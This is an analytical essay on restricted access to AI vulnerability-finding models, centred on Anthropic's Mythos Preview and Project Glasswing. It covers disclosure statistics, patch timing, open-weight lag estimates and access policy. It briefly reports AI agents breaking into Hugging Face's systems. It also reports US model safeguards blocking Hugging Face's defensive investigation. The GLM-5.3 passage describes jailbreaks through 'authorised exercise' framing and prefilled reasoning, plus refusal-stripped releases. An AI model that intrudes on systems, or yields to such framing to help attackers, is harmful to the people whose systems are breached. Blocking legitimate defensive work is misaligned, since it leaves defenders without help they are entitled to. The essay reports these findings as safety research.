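N is the number of flaws published that month in the firm's products. A is 1 from the month the firm got access and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for Microsoft always publishing more than Tenda. The month effect accounts for anything that raised or lowered every firm's numbers. β is the extra growth at firms with access after accounting for both effects.

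Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means that disclosures at these firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model was finding more than bugs that crash programs.

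Individual firms differed a lot, as these monthly averages from Mosk's data show:

| Firm | Access | Before April 2026 | April–May | June–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | from launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | from launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | from launch | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | from launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Huawei | barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Tenda | barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |
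| Oracle | not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |

Apple had the model from the start but hardly published more until June. Oracle was not a named partner, but its numbers more than doubled in April and May. It may have been one of the 40 or so unnamed organisations, or it may have used public models.

### Fix times and attacks

Mosk found no sign that the additional discoveries slowed vendors down. He used the Zero Day Initiative's reports because they come from outside researchers and don't depend on what a vendor finds itself. Vendors with access fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access, still took a median of one day to release fixes for flaws in these vendors' products.

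Both measures leave out flaws still waiting for a fix. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Most of the flaws the partners found were therefore still unpublished, and some may have been waiting to be fixed. Mosk accepts that fixing flaws may become the bottleneck.

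Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already using on the day of publication fell by about 70%. But the number of flaws published each month that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5.

A rough calculation shows how the share of published flaws that are exploited can fall while attackers have as many useful flaws as before. At 29 flaws each, thirteen firms publish 377 a month, and 6.5 exploited flaws are 1.7% of that. If the firms publish two thirds more, or about 630, the same 6.5 are only 1.0%, so the share falls by 40%.

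Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here, because evidence of attacks on their products appears late, a median of 175 days after publication. In the main window he could count only eight exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products, compared with 59 in those of the firms with access. He therefore also compared the firms with access to 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. In that comparison, the fall within one month was too small to distinguish from chance, but the fall within three months was clear.

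The unchanged number is still mildly good news. Public exploit code for these firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did, but attackers did not visibly use the additional flaws. The data are enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

If early access prevents attacks, the effect should appear after a delay. Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. A flaw that Microsoft removed in May would also be most dangerous once attackers have a comparable model and search the same code. Mosk's attack data end on 28 October, which is too soon to test for a delayed effect.

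### Outside researchers

Vendors pay outside researchers for flaws through bug bounties, but few if any independent researchers had access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers with at least one published flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on code from firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in those firms' code and about two and a half times as many in code from non-Chinese firms without access. They were no less likely to be active in a given month.

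This suggests that part of the benefit spread to firms without the model, since experienced researchers began to search their code instead. The effect was small, at about one fewer flaw found every two years in the products of firms with the model, for researchers who had done more than half their work on those products. Their reports were already declining during 2025, so Glasswing may not explain the whole change.

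The firms with access published four times as many flaws found only by newcomers, meaning people with no credited discoveries in 2024. The doubling in Mosk's main result is probably not all due to Mythos Preview. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, but that rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a broader definition. Reports from outsiders tripled, and while some of these people may have worked for other Glasswing partners, many must have used public models or none.

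### Problems with the comparison

Anthropic picked very large vendors with good security teams as partners, and these firms might have pulled ahead in 2026 anyway. Mosk found that the two groups followed similar paths before March, and he found no effect when he set the launch date one year earlier in the analysis. When he allowed the chosen firms their own upward trend, β fell only from 0.784 to 0.687. These checks make a gradual divergence unlikely as the main cause, but they can't rule out some other change in the spring that affected only the largest American vendors. They also don't show what a small vendor would do with the same model.

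Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are more similar to the partners, β was only 0.339, an increase of about 40% that was barely distinguishable from chance. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of these firms may have joined in June. The gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those first months, so the short period explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Firms like Oracle may explain more of it, because if any of the 26 were among the organisations that Anthropic never named, they had access from April and the comparison understates the effect.

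Chinese disclosure rules could also bias Mosk's result. Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk compares changes over time, so constant rules would not affect his result, but a tightening in April 2026 would make Chinese firms seem to find fewer flaws. He looked for signs of a tightening and found none. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the share published by bodies outside their control fell only from 63% to 61%. He concedes that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

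His data also stop at the vendor, so they do not measure coverage. Each of the roughly 470 additional flaws a month starts a patch gap on somebody's machines, and owners who were already behind on updates now have more to install.

### Who should get access first

Anthropic started with organisations whose code many others depend on. It argued in May that fixing that code reduces the risk for billions of people. A more secure browser or operating system does protect users in countries whose companies have no access. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, expects organisations that can check and repair flaws quickly to benefit most, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*. That also favours big vendors. Microsoft has paid staff for this work, while many smaller vendors would get a list of problems they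 couldn't deal with.

Jeff Williams of Contrast Security doubted that wider access alone would help. He told the magazine that most organisations "still remediate at human speed" and that finding more flaws doesn't make software safer unless repairs keep up. He was criticising the June expansion, but his objection applies equally to the first 50 partners and their 10,000 severe flaws.

Some supporters of early access have a national aim. In Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), Brad Medairy of the consultancy Booz Allen argues that the US government needs such models to keep its advantage over adversaries. Booz Allen, which took part in the programme, says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. This national aim fits poorly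 with Anthropic's first argument, because if the goal is to protect the software that most people use, a vendor's nationality should matter less than the number of its users.

#### Excluded countries

Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, appealed to Anthropic's own criterion, reportedly writing to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The June expansion included India, though Anthropic did not name the recipients. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was apparently still negotiating its terms that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

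Mosk compares the ban on Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a private company. If developers keep releasing their best models first to chosen firms in chosen countries, he expects the security of a country's software to depend partly on its access to those models. His own data suggest that the ban harms everyone. Attackers often exploit flaws in Chinese routers and cameras, which people in many countries own, to build large networks of infected devices.

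The case for the ban is still strong. The model writes exploits as well as finding flaws, and Chinese rules would require a vendor that found a flaw with it to tell a ministry within two days, probably before a fix existed. Organisations with access could instead examine widely used Chinese products and report any flaws to the makers, as outside researchers already do. That would protect some owners of those products without giving anyone else access to the model.

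#### Small vendors, researchers and volunteers

Small vendors and independent researchers could use only public models at first. In the spring, the gap between public and restricted models was large. On ExploitBench, which measures how much of an attack a model can build, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in late May, scored 38.1. Public models also limited many of the tasks that security researchers need.

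The October tiers partly address this complaint. Interact Software, which makes internal websites for companies, announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) that it had access to Mythos 5.1 through the Defense tier. Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, followed in November with Mythos 5.2. Neither company has reported any results, so these cases show only that smaller vendors can get access. They got it six or seven months after Google and Microsoft, a long delay if the whole lead lasts about a year. Independent researchers can also apply, but only if they have a record of reporting flaws, so a talented beginner still has to use a public model.

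The Linux Foundation represented volunteer maintainers at the launch, but most of them have encountered Mythos through receiving its reports. Curl, the data transfer tool, recently received 45 from Anthropic. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) gives a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Of the 34 reports he looked at, curl's developers had classed 19 as not vulnerabilities and six as minor vulnerabilities, and were still assessing nine. These figures are consistent with the 94% confirmation rate from outside firms, since a real bug may pose no security risk.

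Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has complained about the growing number of reports and changed how the project handles the less serious ones. He also credits Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed in October. The right to refuse or postpone a scan may matter more to a project like his than access to the model. Anthropic took a step toward this in October by introducing an opt-in scanning service for maintainers.

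In 2017 the chipmakers did not let small cloud companies and volunteer projects know what to fix, whereas defenders without access to Mythos in 2026 could at least search their own code for flaws with weaker models.

#### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic chooses the partners and also sells the product. The Decoder remarked that with Claude Security, Anthropic is in effect selling protection against the threat that Glasswing draws attention to. Hindustan Times was more suspicious and suggested that scarcity helps to justify a premium price. It recalled that OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worked there, and then released it in stages the same year.

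The comparison with GPT-2 has held up poorly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The ability is real, but the company providing access still has a conflict of interest, because it profits from that access and so has reasons to favour large customers. It has published little about whom it turned down.

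A government could make some of these decisions instead. In May, the Trump administration prepared an executive order that would have set up a way to tell critical institutions about flaws found by AI models before the models became public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the signing fell through at the last minute, reportedly because Trump and the technology industry objected. A hospital without the means or permission to run Mythos could still have used a warning about its own software. But such a scheme would have the same leak risk as any embargo with many members.

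## What changes when the thing withheld is a capability

An embargo keeps one flaw secret, while a developer that keeps its model closed withholds a tool that can find many flaws. Most other differences between the two practices follow from this.

| | Embargo | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| What insiders have | knowledge of one flaw or a few related ones | use of a model that can find many flaws |
| Who sets the end date | the finder, the vendor and sometimes a coordinator | whoever first releases a comparable open-weight model |
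| Whether insiders can extend it | yes, if they all agree | no, although a better model starts a new lead |
| What closes the exposure | installing one fix on the affected machines | finding and fixing every flaw within the model's reach, then installing all the fixes |
| What a leak would be | someone reveals the flaw or releases a fix early | someone steals the model, misuses an account or copies the ability |

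### Competitors set the end date

The precedent is weakest because a capability lead has no agreed end date. Participants in an embargo choose a date and plan their work around it, and several were unprepared when the Spectre and Meltdown embargo ended just six days early. Glasswing's partners had only Anthropic's June estimate that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model that came close on at least one important test arrived in under three months.

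The best available warning of when the lead would end came from the competitor. Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said in June that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Defenders could have treated his estimate as a rough end date, though no coordinator could have held him to it.

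Restricting a closed model further does not extend its lead. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took those models away from defenders without delaying Z.ai.

Without a set date for the end of the lead, vendors also lose a reason to hurry. They can still get a 90-day deadline for each flaw a restricted model finds, but that deadline isn't tied to when the lead ends. If a lead lasts 143 days, a vendor that hears of a flaw on day 60 can meet its deadline and still release the fix a week after the lead is over.

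Defenders lose less when a lead ends early than when an embargo does, because every flaw they have already fixed stays fixed. If an embargo breaks before the fix is ready, the months of secrecy may have protected nobody. A better closed model also starts a new lead, but only for flaws that the older model could not find, because attackers with an equivalent of the older model can look for the rest.

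### Fewer ways to leak

One careless sentence can reveal an embargoed flaw, and the disclosure can't be undone. A Glasswing partner uses the model through an account, without receiving its parameters, and Anthropic can close the account if someone misuses it. Adding a partner therefore threatens a lead less than adding an insider threatens an embargo. In the survival formula given earlier, the leak term *n·h* is probably small for a lead, with most of the risk coming from *r*, the outsiders who develop the capability on their own. The case for telling few people about Spectre and Meltdown therefore only weakly supports giving few people access to a model. But partners also collect unpublished flaws, thousands in this case, and those can leak like any other secret.

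Competitors might also copy an ability by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved the claim, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. If it is true, the copied models were publicly available, which would be a reason to restrict access to stronger ones.

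Some attackers may never have been behind the defenders. A lead, as defined here, ends with an open-weight release, but a government or company could have an equally good model and say nothing. The Chinese security company 360 claimed in June that its system for finding flaws was equivalent to Mythos, though nobody has verified this. Measuring the lead to the next open-weight release would overstate how long defenders are ahead of an attacker with such a system.

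### Measured leads on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag by finding a closed model with similar scores to a new open-weight model and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Other estimates run from under six months to more than a year:

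- Four months on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, according to AISI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 in CAISI's own assessment.
- Just under seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.
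- 5.7 months in a study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, which rated models by how long their tasks would take a person.
- Six to seven months in an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI that Lbath and colleagues cite.
- About eight months on twelve security benchmarks, in the estimate by Lbath and colleagues, with a range of 5.4 to 10.
- Ten to fourteen months from the first AI system to find and prove flaws in real software unaided to the first documented open-weight system that did the same.

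Most of the disagreement comes from the periods and tasks the researchers chose. The eight-month figure describes record-setting models since 2024, while AISI's latest figure covers two open models from 2026. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so both results are consistent with a shrinking lag. The lag is also larger on long attacks than on short tasks, perhaps because long attacks need sustained planning as well as hacking skill. AISI trusts the long-attack result less because it has fewer such tests.

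The longest estimate uses different start and end points. It includes the time needed after an open model's release to build an agent around it, run the agent on real software, get the flaws confirmed and publish the results, so Lbath and colleagues call these delays upper bounds. Attackers can skip the publishing, so the benchmark figures are safer for planning.

Benchmarks can also make a lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits was hard to see at first because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. The estimates based on release dates also leave out the time a closed model spent inside its developer's laboratory before release.

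### GLM-5.3, August 2026

AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai came close within weeks with GLM-5.3. It announced the model and published its scores on 14 August, and Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters the same day. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Z.ai supplied all these figures, including those for Mythos 5, and nobody had checked them independently.

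The improvement came entirely from post-training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, so Z.ai didn't need a new base model. Z.ai also writes there that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". In June Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, had argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Such shortages may still slow Chinese developers, but GLM-5.3 suggests they can quickly improve a model's hacking ability without training a new one from scratch.

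Z.ai withheld the weights for about two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and let selected security partners test the model. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is also the longest embargo that the Linux distributions' private list accepts. That is enough time to fix some flaws, but it leaves system owners almost no time to install the fixes.

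#### Z.ai's case for open release

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. The lab wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield," in a post quoted by Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It offered to scan open-source projects and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them severe.

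This argument is strongest for the people Glasswing reached late or not at all. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a practical reason to agree. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company investigated with the open model GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. The developer of an open model cannot block such work or withdraw the model partway through.

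But attackers get the same freedom. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's tests of the safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when researchers described the attack as an authorised exercise and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. A version altered to remove refusals complied every time, and several developers released such versions within days of the launch.

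#### How close it came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic also ran both models on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference, but the results are also consistent with a real advantage for Mythos Preview of up to about six percentage points. On 17 September CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier on its combined cyber tests. Four months before the release was late April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the two results agree. CAISI's result matters more here because Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

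Both results are about parts of an attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that required coordinating a whole operation, and the model completed three at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular also found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws in open-source code. The model may therefore be worse at finding new flaws than its scores suggest, although Anthropic's researchers used it to find several unknown flaws in a browser and chain them into an attack.

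By September, Mythos Preview had more or less lost its lead in turning a known browser flaw into an exploit, but it probably still led in running a long attack from start to finish.

### A time budget for one flaw

Z.ai released the weights in August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company first spent two weeks on safety evaluation. The release therefore came on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April. Partners that had the model in March had a few more weeks before the release.

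Suppose defenders want half of the affected machines to have a fix by day 143. The days needed to find the flaw, confirm it, fix it and install the fix must then add up to no more than 143:

find + confirm + fix + install ≤ 143

Assume that confirming a flaw takes 14 days. Vendors typically need about 100 days for a fix, and silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines in the 2015 study. These steps total 141 days, so the model must find the flaw by day 2. If the vendor takes only 14 days, the average that Anthropic reported for severe bugs that maintainers had patched, the model can find the flaw as late as day 88.

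Changing one figure at a time shows where defenders can gain the most:

| Change | Latest useful day to find the flaw |
|---|---|
| none | day 2 |
| confirmation takes 7 days, not 14 | day 9 |
| silent updates take 14 days, not 27 | day 15 |
| owners update by hand, in 41 days | 12 days before access began |
| the fix takes 50 days, not 100 | day 52 |
| the fix takes 14 days | day 88 |
| the lead lasts 4 months (122 days) | 19 days before access began |
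| the lead lasts 8 months (243 days) | day 102 |

Saving a day at any step helps equally, but the fix has by far the most days to cut. If a model found flaws at an even rate over the 143 days, about 62% of them would meet the target with a 14-day fix, but only about 1% would with a 100-day fix. The length of the lead matters just as much, though defenders cannot change it.

Patching half of the machines is a modest target. If the number of unpatched machines keeps halving every 27 days, patching 90% of them takes about 90 days. Even with a 14-day fix, the model would have to find the flaw by day 25 to meet the 90% target.

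The 14 days budgeted for confirmation are also probably much too short for many of Anthropic's candidate flaws, since outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them by November. The budget also leaves out attackers who work backwards from a published fix, which some can do with models they already have. On the other hand, attackers won't necessarily find a given flaw on day 144.

### Planning for a short lead

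#### Which software to search first

Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to search their most exposed code first. The time budget is a reason to consider repair times too. Of two equally exposed products, the one that takes longer to fix and update should come first, because its flaws must be found earlier to be repaired before the lead ends. A browser whose maker can fix flaws in two weeks can wait longer than an operating system component that needs three months.

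Some products cannot be fixed in time. If a security camera's manufacturer needs 100 days to produce a fix and its owners update by hand, the fix will miss the target even if the flaw is found on the first day. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap open-weight attack tools are most dangerous to equipment of this kind, because companies rarely patch it and often do not know they have it. Until fixes arrive, isolating the camera from the rest of the network protects its owner more than another bug report.

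#### Fixing before finding more

Once maintainers have more confirmed flaws than they can fix before the lead ends, finding another usually protects nobody in time and adds another secret to keep. An exception is a flaw serious enough to take the place of one already in the queue. Otherwise, the money and the model's time are better spent on patches.

AI systems can increasingly write security fixes. Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2025 Google's CodeMender had got 72 fixes into open-source projects. In 2026 OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. Both figures come from the companies that developed the systems, and a fix that nobody withdraws may still leave part of the flaw in place.

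#### Widening access on a schedule

The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June joined on day 56. If they could fix flaws in 14 days, they had 32 days left to find flaws in time to meet the target. Those that joined in October, when Anthropic opened its three tiers, joined on day 182 or later, more than five weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. They gained access to a stronger model than GLM-5.3, but the first lead had already ended on at least one kind of task.

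A developer planning another restricted release could assume a lead of four months, the low end of AISI's estimate. If confirming a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes 55 days, flaws must be found by day 67 for the fixes to be installed before the lead ends. Every organisation able to repair its own code should therefore have access within the first two months, and preferably much sooner. Publishing the entry requirements and dates on the first day would let later groups meet the security conditions and find staff while they wait. Vetting is still necessary because one criminal with an account can do harm before anyone closes it. But admitting more organisations is unlikely to end the whole lead, so there is little reason to keep the group small.

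#### Protections that need no patch

Some measures work even against flaws nobody has found. Anthropic recommended several in May, including stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and full logs of network activity. A second login check would not stop an attack that bypasses the login page, as the cPanel attack did, but logs could still help the network's owner notice it.

The evidence is better for reducing what an attacker can reach. In studies that Lbath and colleagues collected, removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel eliminated 50% to 85% of the code open to attack. After Google's Chrome browser began to keep websites in separate processes, reports of bugs that let one site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months. These bug counts are small, and nobody has tested either measure against an attacker using AI.

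Rewriting software in memory-safe languages, which prevent many of the errors that attackers exploit, has the strongest record. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But six years is much longer than any lead, so a developer cannot count on rewriting software to protect users before the next open-weight release.

### Whether a few months justify the cost

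Critics of restriction can point out that it withholds less than it seems to. Lbath and colleagues found that AI agents could already find, prove and fix flaws in real software without human help by October 2025, half a year before Glasswing. In June Axios reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own product beat Mythos in several tests. OpenAI had also loosened the restrictions on its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. As for vetting, Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect of identity checks on misuse.

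The drawbacks are easier to see. Defenders without access use weaker tools, and those with access can lose it. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after the US order, developers and businesses began to doubt whether they could rely on American AI, and Chinese competitors gained a chance to win customers. If customers switch to open-weight models for this reason, they help fund the companies that catch up with the leading closed models, so restriction could shorten later leads.

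But if other tools find the same bugs, defenders also lose less by not having Mythos, so restriction does less harm as well as less good. The objection also fits poorly with Mozilla's results on Firefox, where Mythos Preview did far better than an earlier public model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day, and defenders would have had no head start for any of these fixes.

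Attackers may be slower than this comparison assumes. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen was not very good and that most criminals lacked the skill to use these models at scale. If he is right, an immediate release would have done less damage. Defenders would also have more time after a lead ends, so a short lead would be more useful than the budget suggests.

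The balance also depends on which ability a developer restricts. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Restricting flaw-finding therefore gives defenders less time than restricting exploit-writing, and it denies small vendors the help they most need. Anthropic's public Fable models already take roughly the second approach by refusing requests for working exploits. This is hard to maintain in practice, because a defender sometimes needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.
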